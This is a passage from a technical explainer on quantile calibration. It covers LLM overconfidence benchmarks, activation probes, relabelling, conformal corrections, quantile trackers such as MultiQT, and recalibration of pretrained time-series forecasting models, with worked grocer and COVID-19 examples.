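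Grouping the questions by number of searches is fairer, since a model finishes searching before anyone knows the outcome. Coverage was about 86% when a model searched once and 65% when it searched five times. Harder questions probably needed more searching, and their intervals were not wide enough. But the figures combine all 11 models, so part of the drop could be due to less calibrated models searching more.

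When Qin and Andriushchenko asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, the models gave wider intervals at the higher levels, but the gap between stated and actual coverage also grew. When they didn't specify a level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%. Longer reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78%.

### Which side did the outcomes miss?

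Qin and Andriushchenko attribute the low coverage to overconfidence. But as in the earlier examples, coverage alone doesn't show whether intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place. If nearly all of the 20.9% of outcomes outside Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals were above them, its upper bounds were much too low, and its lower bounds may have been too low as well.

*QuantSightBench* does not report separately how often outcomes fell below and above the models' intervals. The models' answers would allow one to count how many outcomes were below the lower bound, below the median and above the upper bound. These counts would still be slightly ambiguous, because a 90% interval doesn't have to leave 5% on each side. A prompt that asked for the 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles would remove this ambiguity.

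The published scores don't settle the question either. Qin and Andriushchenko describe Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals as wide but still often wrong, which would suggest bad placement. But they infer the width from an interval score, which is the width plus 20 times the distance of any miss, both on a logarithmic scale. Narrow intervals that missed by a lot would produce the same high score.

### Asking for 99% and getting 65%

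*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced another benchmark, FermiEval, which uses rough-estimation problems from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). Models had to give intervals whose ends were whole-number powers of ten. The main tests used small, older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and limited them to short answers. Their 99% intervals contained the official answer about 65% of the time on average.

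Coverage was nearly the same whether the researchers asked for 90% or 99%, much as the Harvard students' surprises hardly depended on the requested level. Because the answers are whole powers of ten, a correct 90% interval would often cover more than 90% of them, so the true shortfall is larger than it looks. But some official answers, such as the weight of all the ants on Earth, are themselves estimates, and errors in them would make the models look worse.

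Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation based on *truncated belief*. They assume that a model's knowledge implies a full distribution for the answer, but that the model uses only a slice of it each time someone asks. The slice is randomly positioned and contains a fixed share β of the probability. The model then reports the correct quantiles of the slice as if they were the quantiles of the full distribution.

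If the full distribution is calibrated, an interval with nominal coverage c will therefore cover a share β × c of outcomes. Raising c towards 100% can't raise coverage above β. With β = 0.65, the account roughly fits the results for GPT-4o-mini, whose observed coverages have standard errors of about two percentage points:

| Requested coverage | Predicted coverage with β = 0.65 | Observed coverage |
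|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 95% | 61.8% | 59% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 64% |

The model might instead add roughly the same number of powers of ten on each side of its best guess, whatever level it is asked for. This simpler explanation fits about as well.

Repeating each question many times would distinguish the two. Under the truncated-belief account, the slice moves, so the bounds should vary. With β = 0.65 and a requested coverage of 90%, a single lower bound could be anywhere from the 0.03-quantile to the 0.38-quantile of the full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that the 0.05-quantile of many such lower bounds approaches the 0.05-quantile of the full distribution, and that the 0.95-quantile of the upper bounds approaches its 0.95-quantile. An interval between these two estimates should therefore reach 90% coverage. If the model gives almost the same narrow interval every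 time, combining its answers will change little. The paper reports no such experiment.

Counting the misses on each side of the interval separately would be an easier test, because it could use existing answers. The slice is equally likely to be too far to the left or to the right, so a calibrated full distribution would produce equal numbers of misses on each side, about 21% each at the 90% level. The published results of FermiEval and *QuantSightBench* give only the total. Unequal numbers would be evidence against the account, but they could also mean that the full distribution was biased.

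There is some evidence that GPT-4o-mini was more uncertain than its stated intervals showed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text (a *token*), and here one token could hold the whole exponent. The researchers built intervals from the most probable exponents, and these covered 85%, 89% and 90% of answers at the three levels. At the 90% level, these intervals covered far more answers than the stated ones but had a worse interval score, so they must often have been very wide. The paper also tests a conformal correction, which adjusts intervals using questions with known answers.

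### Quantiles read from inside the model

Token probabilities are less convenient for a number such as 1,482, which can take several tokens. The usual approach is to have the model generate many answers and sort them, which is slow. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tried a faster one in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*. They gave the language model Llama-2-7B a series of numbers to continue and recorded its *activations*, the values its network computes internally, before it generated anything.

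They then trained a small separate network, called a *probe*, to predict quantiles from the activations. One part of the probe predicts the number's order of magnitude and another predicts its value on that scale. The probe learned the quantiles with the pinball loss from 100 answers per series that Llama had generated in the ordinary way.

On artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of Llama's own answers, and its 95% intervals about 96%. On real series, the coverage of the 90% intervals depended on what the probe had seen in training:

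| Training data for the probe | Share of Llama's answers inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Other series from the same real datasets | 88.5% |
| Different real datasets | 82.1% |
| Artificial series only | 67.7% |

These figures measure how well the probe imitates Llama, not how often the intervals contain the actual next value of the series. Suppose Llama's answers are correctly centred but have half the correct standard deviation. A perfect probe's 90% intervals would contain 90% of Llama's answers but, if the errors were normal, only 59% of actual values.

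Piskorz and colleagues compared point predictions with the actual next values. The probe's prediction of Llama's mean answer had a mean squared error of 0.0562, almost the same as the 0.0555 for the mean of Llama's 100 answers. The probe is therefore a quick substitute for generating many answers when a user wants a single best guess. One could use the same series to check the probe's quantiles against the actual next values.

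## How can miscalibrated quantiles be corrected, and at what cost?

If the grocer's predicted 0.9-quantiles are too low, the simplest repair is to use the calibration curve to choose a higher predicted quantile and order up to that. Other repairs move the quantiles by a fixed amount, adjust them after every outcome, or change how the model learns. All can bring the pooled curve closer to the diagonal, but the quantiles may still be miscalibrated on particular days, such as Saturdays.

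### Reading the curve backwards

Kuleshov and colleagues keep the values that a model predicts and change the levels attached to them. This *relabelling* has three steps:

1. Set aside some outcomes that the model did not see in training, and compute the PIT of each.
2. For each level p, find R(p), the share of these PIT values at or below p. This is the quantile calibration curve.
3. For a corrected τ-quantile, find the level p at which R(p) = τ, and use the model's p-quantile.

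If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall at or below the model's 0.95-quantile, for instance, that value becomes the corrected 0.8-quantile.

When normal forecasts are half a standard deviation too low, R(p) = Φ(z_p − 0.5). A corrected 0.9-quantile needs z_p − 0.5 = 1.28, so z_p is 1.78 and p is 0.963. The same calculation at other levels gives:

| Level wanted | Level to read from the model |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.217 |
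| 0.5 | 0.691 |
| 0.9 | 0.963 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 |

With real data, R is a step function. In the grocer's ten-day record, the ninth-smallest PIT value was 0.95, so the model's 0.95-quantile becomes the corrected 0.9-quantile. The smallest was 0.04, so the model's 0.04-quantile becomes the corrected 0.1-quantile. On a day with a predicted median of 100 kilograms, the corrected 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles are 54 and 145 kilograms instead of 60 and 140.

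Kuleshov and colleagues recommend fitting R by isotonic regression, which keeps the fitted curve from falling as the level rises. For a full predictive distribution, the shares already rise with the level, so the fit passes through every point. When a model predicts separate quantiles and some of them cross, the shares can fall as the level rises, and the fit then has to depart from some of the points.

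A curve drawn from the same outcomes used to fit the correction will lie on the diagonal by construction, so checking the correction requires other outcomes. When data are scarce, Kuleshov and colleagues suggest splitting them into several parts, training one model without each part, and fitting each model's correction on the part it did not see. The final forecast averages the models. This uses all the data, but it multiplies the computation needed for training and breaks Dawid's rule against peeping if the data form a time series.

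Noise in the curve also carries over to the correction. With 100 held-out outcomes, the standard error at level 0.9 is three percentage points, so using those outcomes to correct a perfect forecast would typically leave the coverage of its 0.9-quantile about three points off. In the experiments of Kuleshov and colleagues, relabelling reduced the calibration error of a neural network on all eight datasets. A Bayesian linear regression was better calibrated than the network before correction on most of the datasets, and relabelling reduced its error on six and increased it slightly on two.

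Relabelling moves a quantile further when the forecast is wider, which is appropriate if the quantile's error also grows with the width. Suppose forecasts are always 10 kilograms too low, with a standard deviation of 10 kilograms on half the days and 40 on the rest. After relabelling, demand is at or below the 0.9-quantile on 84% of the days with narrow forecasts and 96% of the days with wide ones. Adding 10 kilograms to every forecast would correct both exactly. If the forecasts were instead always half a standard deviation too low, relabelling would be exact, whereas adding the best constant, about 9 kilograms, would give 96% on the days with narrow forecasts and 84% on the days with wide ones.

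### Conformal correction

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that set the size of such constants from held-out errors, with a guarantee that does not depend on the model. Romano, Patterson and Candès adapted it to quantiles in 2019 as *conformalized quantile regression*. Allain, Da Veiga and Staber (2026), in *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares*, describe the method and test variants of it. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, the method computes the score

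max(l − y, y − u).

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, counted as positive if the outcome is outside the interval and negative if it is inside. To correct an interval that should miss a share α of outcomes, one sorts the scores of m held-out cases from lowest to highest, takes the score with rank (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, and moves both ends outwards by that score. If the score is negative, the interval shrinks.

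For the grocer's 80% intervals, the ten scores in ascending order are −40, −28, −21, −13, −13, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8. The required rank is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, rounded up to 9. The ninth score is 6, so the interval from 60 to 140 kilograms widens by 6 kilograms at each end, to 54 and 146.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. Assume that the held-out days and the new day are *exchangeable*, which means that every order of them was equally probable. The new day's score is then equally likely to take any of the eleven ranks among all the scores, so the probability that it is at most the ninth of the old ones is at least 9/11, or 82%. In general,

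P(outcome inside the corrected interval) ≥ 1 − α

for any model and any number of held-out cases large enough for the required rank to exist. The probability is an average over possible samples and new cases. It does not apply to each kind of day separately, and it fails if demand is trending, because the order of the days then matters.

### One correction or one for each tail?

Conformalized quantile regression with a single correction moves both ends of an interval outwards by the same amount, so it can't fix two quantiles that are both too low. For example, when forecasts are half a standard deviation too low, their 80% intervals cover 74.5% of outcomes. Moving each end outwards by about 0.16 standard deviations brings coverage to 80%, but 2.6% of outcomes then fall below the interval and 17.4% above it, rather than 10% on each side. Both quantiles are still too low, and the lower one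 is further off than before.

The alternative is to compute l − y and y − u separately and correct each end from its own scores. With enough data, this moves both ends up by 0.5, which leaves 10% of outcomes in each tail and makes the interval 11% shorter than the jointly corrected one. It also gives a stronger guarantee. With target miss rates of α₁ for the lower end and α₂ for the upper end, an outcome falls below the interval with probability at most α₁ and above it with probability at most α₂.

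Correcting each end separately can widen the interval when the curve is not lopsided. For the grocer's ten days, the correction at each end is the score with rank 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, rounded up to 10, which is the largest score on that side. The lower end moves down by 6 kilograms and the upper end up by 8, so the interval is 2 kilograms wider than under the joint correction.

Allain and colleagues measured how much separate corrections for the two tails lengthen 90% intervals on twelve real datasets, including house prices, bicycle rentals and concrete strength. They used conformalized quantile regression and a method of their own, and repeated each comparison ten times. Separate corrections gave longer intervals in 69% of cases. The average increase was 1.5%, but it was 8.3% for conformalized quantile regression on a dataset of car fuel consumption. That dataset had 146 held-out cars, so only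 about seven determined the correction for each 5% tail.

The extra width did not improve *local* coverage. Allain and colleagues picked ten random test cases, grouped each with its 100 nearest neighbours, and found the lowest coverage in any group for each tail. This lowest coverage differed from the intended 95% by 3.2 percentage points on average, whichever correction they used.

This is a good reason not to correct the tails separately by default, but it applies less to a model with a lopsided curve. One constant per tail was unlikely to help the worst-served groups, because every group gets the same constant. The comparison also did not report how many outcomes fell beyond each end overall, which the stronger guarantee concerns. A grocer who orders up to the upper quantile needs that quantile to be right, and a joint correction does not guarantee that.

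Allain and colleagues also propose a compromise that learns the distances from the prediction to the lower and upper ends separately, but adds a penalty that pulls the two distances together. The data determine how strong the penalty is. In simulations with symmetric noise, the method left the ends fully separate less often with 200 training cases than with 100. Small samples can look lopsided by chance, and a correction with fully separate ends will fit some of that chance asymmetry.

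### Correcting after every outcome

A correction fitted once goes out of date when conditions change. The *quantile tracker*, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani published in 2023, keeps adjusting instead. It adds an offset θ to the predicted τ-quantile and updates the offset after each outcome:

new θ = old θ − η × (c − τ),

where c is 1 if the outcome was at or below the corrected quantile and 0 if it was above, and η is a step size. With τ = 0.9 and a step size of 10 kilograms, the grocer raises the offset by 9 kilograms after a day when demand exceeds the quantile and lowers it by 1 kilogram after any other day. The offset stays level in the long run only if demand exceeds the quantile on one day in ten.

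Adding up T updates gives

observed frequency − τ = (first θ − last θ) / (ηT).

The gap therefore shrinks towards zero as long as the offset stays bounded. If the model's errors never exceed some bound R, an offset above R puts every outcome at or below the quantile, which brings the offset back down. Ding and colleagues restate the resulting guarantee that, for an offset starting at zero, the gap is at most (R + η)/(ηT). If the model is never wrong by more than 100 kilograms, the bound is 5.5 percentage points after 200 days and 1.1 after 1,000. The guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, so it still holds during trends, price wars and pandemics.

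It is still only a guarantee about the average. Quantiles that are too low all spring and too high all summer can satisfy it.

### Why tracked quantiles cross

Tracking several levels separately can put the quantiles in the wrong order. Suppose demand lands between the predicted median and the predicted 0.75-quantile. The median was too low, so its offset rises by half a step, while the offset of the 0.75-quantile falls by a quarter of a step. If the two quantiles were less than three quarters of a step apart, they cross. Ding and colleagues ran separate trackers on one-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from 15 teams in 50 states, each with 23 quantile levels. On average, at least two quantiles were in the wrong order in 87% of weeks.

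Sorting the quantiles before publishing them restores the order but breaks the guarantee. Ding and colleagues prove this with a sequence of eight outcomes that repeats for ever. The version here uses a step size of 10 kilograms and measures everything relative to an uncorrected forecast of zero:

| Day | Tracked median | Tracked 0.75-quantile | Outcome | At or below median? | At or below 0.75-quantile? |
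|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | no | no |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 6 | no | yes |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 7 | yes | no |
| 4 | 5 | 12.5 | −20 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | −20 | yes | yes |
| 6 | −5 | 7.5 | −20 | yes | yes |
| 7 | −10 | 5 | 0 | no | yes |
| 8 | −5 | 2.5 | 0 | no | yes |

After day 8 both offsets are back at zero. The unsorted quantiles have the right frequencies, 4/8 and 6/8, but on day 3 they are in the wrong order. Sorting makes 5 the median and 10 the 0.75-quantile, which swaps that day's "yes" and "no", so the frequencies become 3/8 and 7/8. The trackers don't correct this error, because they update from the unsorted quantiles. Replacing the crossed pair with its average, 7.5, also fails, because both answers on day 3 become "yes" and the 0.75-quantile again ends up at 7/8.

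Ding and colleagues' method, *MultiQT*, keeps a hidden offset for each level and repeats three steps:

1. Add the hidden offsets to the model's quantiles.
2. Put the results in order by isotonic regression, which averages neighbours that have crossed, and publish them.
3. Update each hidden offset according to whether the outcome was at or below the *published* quantile.

The formula for the gap now applies to the published quantiles. The hidden offsets could still drift apart without limit, but the third step works against this. On day 3 the hidden median is 10 and the hidden 0.75-quantile is 5, so MultiQT publishes 7.5 for both. The outcome of 7 is below both published values, so the hidden median falls by 5 and the hidden 0.75-quantile by only 2.5, which halves the distance by which they are crossed. If the outcome had been above both, the median would have risen by 5 and the 0.75-quantile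 by 7.5, with the same effect. Ding and colleagues show that the seemingly simpler method of starting each update from the published offsets also fails, because it discards the record of past errors.

The proof covers any sequence of outcomes with bounded errors, but the bound it gives is very loose. With 23 levels from 0.01 to 0.99, and errors of up to ten times the step size, the bound falls below five percentage points only after about 400 million steps. The case for using MultiQT on a few years of data therefore depends on experiments.

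### COVID-19 deaths in California

The California forecasts mentioned earlier came from RobertWalraven-ESG, a team in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. They were too narrow and too low, especially in the upper quantiles, which a hospital would have relied on to plan for a bad week. Ding and colleagues went through the roughly 120 weeks in order, using MultiQT to correct each forecast from earlier outcomes alone. The corrections raised the upper quantiles and moved the calibration curve almost onto the diagonal.

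For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, MultiQT reduced each of the 15 teams' calibration error, averaged over the 50 states. Outcomes for the longer horizons arrived up to three weeks later, which weakens the guarantee, but calibration still improved. Ding and colleagues also corrected day-ahead forecasts for 264 wind and 226 solar sites in Texas. For production at 10 a.m., the wind quantiles were generally too high and the solar forecasts too narrow, and MultiQT brought both close to the diagonal.

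After such a correction, a good calibration curve is no longer evidence of a good model. The tracker is guaranteed to push the observed frequencies towards the nominal levels even if the original forecast is zero every week. The pinball loss is a better measure of whether the forecasts became more useful. For the COVID-19 forecasts, it hardly changed, and often improved slightly. Removing a constant bias should lower the loss, so the continual movement of the offsets probably cancelled part of this improvement. For the solar forecasts, which had been extremely badly calibrated, the loss generally fell a good deal.

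The step size controls this trade-off. Larger steps bring the frequencies to their nominal levels sooner, but they also make the quantiles jump after each outcome, which can raise the pinball loss. In their experiments, Ding and colleagues set the step to a tenth of a typical large recent error, which favours calibration.

Deaths in California also rose and fell in waves. An offset that grew while deaths were rising remains when they start to fall, and it pushes the forecasts too high until enough low outcomes have reduced it. Separate calibration curves for weeks when deaths were rising and weeks when they were falling could show this, but the single curve for all 120 weeks can't.

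### What a single map cannot repair

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* examines how much relabelling can achieve for pretrained models. It proves that if the pooled calibration curve is continuous, some map from old levels to new ones removes the pooled error. Such a map cannot fully correct errors that differ between horizons. If the grocer's 0.9-quantiles are too high for tomorrow and too low for next week, reading a higher level from the model improves next week's forecasts but worsens tomorrow's. The paper proves that no single map can bring the average error across horizons below half the original horizon gap.

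Relabelling can even worsen errors that depend on the predicted value. The study constructs forecasts for which every relabelling that removes the pooled error raises the conditional error by almost 0.5.

The study then corrected 14 models on 42 dataset configurations. It fitted each map by isotonic regression on the earliest 20% of the forecasts and tested it on the later ones. On average, the pooled error fell by 37%, the horizon-wise error by 19% and the conditional error by 15%. These are the changes for seven of the models:

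| Model | Pooled error | Horizon-wise error | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5-Base | −62% | −39% | −32% |
| Sundial | −58% | −39% | −34% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | −51% | −29% | −26% |
| Chronos-2 | −40% | −17% | −15% |
| TiRex | −16% | −5% | −6% |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | −12% | −4% | −5% |
| Moirai-Large | −12% | −1% | −2% |

The models with the worst pooled curves improved most, because a single map could correct much of their error. The better models improved only slightly, and the horizon-wise error did not improve in 38% of all combinations of model and dataset. Correcting a model whose curve is already close to the diagonal may not be worthwhile.

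Relabelling raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic in Seattle from 77% to 91%. For Moirai-Small's forecasts of air pollution, which were too extreme at both ends, it reduced the conditioning gap only from 0.041 to 0.038. A single map moves the quantiles for high and low predictions in the same direction, but these forecasts needed opposite changes.

Fitting a separate correction map for each horizon or range of predicted values can correct miscalibration that varies between them, but each map has less data. With 50 past forecasts of 64 steps each, a pooled correction can use 3,200 outcomes, though these are not independent. A map for one horizon has only 50, so its estimate of coverage at level 0.9 has a standard error of about four percentage points. Separate maps help only where miscalibration differs between horizons or ranges by more than the noise the maps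 add.

### Drift and the outer quantiles

The study of pretrained models also measured how much the passage of time weakens the correction. The pooled error fell by 37% when the study fitted the map to the earliest forecasts, and by 67% when it fitted the map to forecasts drawn at random from the whole period. Random selection lets the correction learn from the same months in which it is tested, which nobody can do in practice, so an evaluation that splits the data this way will overstate the improvement.

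An outdated correction can be worse than none. Take the grocer's nine-day average, which lags half a standard deviation behind rising demand. A correction fitted during the rise adds that half back. If demand then starts to fall at the same rate, the average is half a standard deviation too high, and the correction makes it a full one. About 39% of outcomes will fall below the 0.1-quantile, compared with 22% without the correction. (These figures ignore the noise in the average.)

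Outer quantiles pose a different problem, because correcting them often requires values that the model does not supply. For forecasts half a standard deviation too low, the corrected 0.9-quantile is the model's 0.963-quantile. Many pretrained models stop at 0.9, so this correction requires extrapolation. The study compared isotonic regression with three other ways of fitting the map and found little difference at the fitted levels, where all of them estimate the same curve. The methods differed mainly in the tails, where *Platt scaling*, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve instead of following each point, did best.

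Conformal corrections avoid the extrapolation but need enough held-out cases. With fewer than 99, no finite conformal correction can guarantee coverage for a 0.99-quantile. A tracker can always produce a number, but it raises a high quantile much faster than it lowers one. At level 0.99 with a step of 10 kilograms, one exceedance raises the quantile by 9.9 kilograms, while each day without one lowers it by 0.1 kilograms. A quantile that starts 20 kilograms too high therefore takes at least 200 days to come down.

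### Sharpness, and repairing the model instead

Widening forecasts that were too narrow removes only false sharpness. The loss is real when a correction widens every forecast to make up for errors that a better model would not make. In the earlier example of badly estimated coefficients, the 0.9-quantile was too high for half the inputs and too low for the rest. Raising every quantile by 0.16 standard deviations brings the overall frequency from 87.3% to 90%, with 97.4% in the first group and 82.6% in the second. The pooled curve no longer shows a fault at that level, but the first group's quantiles are even further too high and the second group's are still too low. More data or fewer input variables would have helped both groups.

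Holding out data for the correction can make such errors worse. If a grocer's model has 30 inputs and the grocer holds out 100 of 300 days, the model trains on only 200. Its observed frequency at level 0.9 before correction then drops from about 86% to about 84%, according to the formula of Bai and colleagues.

It therefore makes sense to look for the cause of the miscalibration before correcting the quantiles. A trend term removes a lag whether demand is rising or falling, while a constant removes it only until the trend turns. A model that forecasts the logarithm or cube root of demand can get the skewness right on every day, not just in the pooled curve. The remaining correction is then smaller. The curve from before the correction is still worth keeping, because it will show if the model becomes miscalibrated again.

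Another option is to make calibration part of training by minimising

average loss + λ × calibration error,

where a larger λ gives calibration more weight. The calibration error belongs to a group of forecasts and not to any single one, so training has to compute it over batches of cases. It also relies on counts, which jump from one value to the next and give a neural network no slope to follow, so in practice the penalty uses a smooth approximation.

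Such a penalty can change what the model learns about each input, which relabelling can't do. But it can also worsen calibration elsewhere, as the tail penalty did for British wind forecasts. A flexible network may satisfy the penalty on its training data and still be miscalibrated on new data, so its calibration still needs to be checked on held-out data. Anyone using a pretrained model without changing its training can only correct the quantiles afterwards or use a different model.
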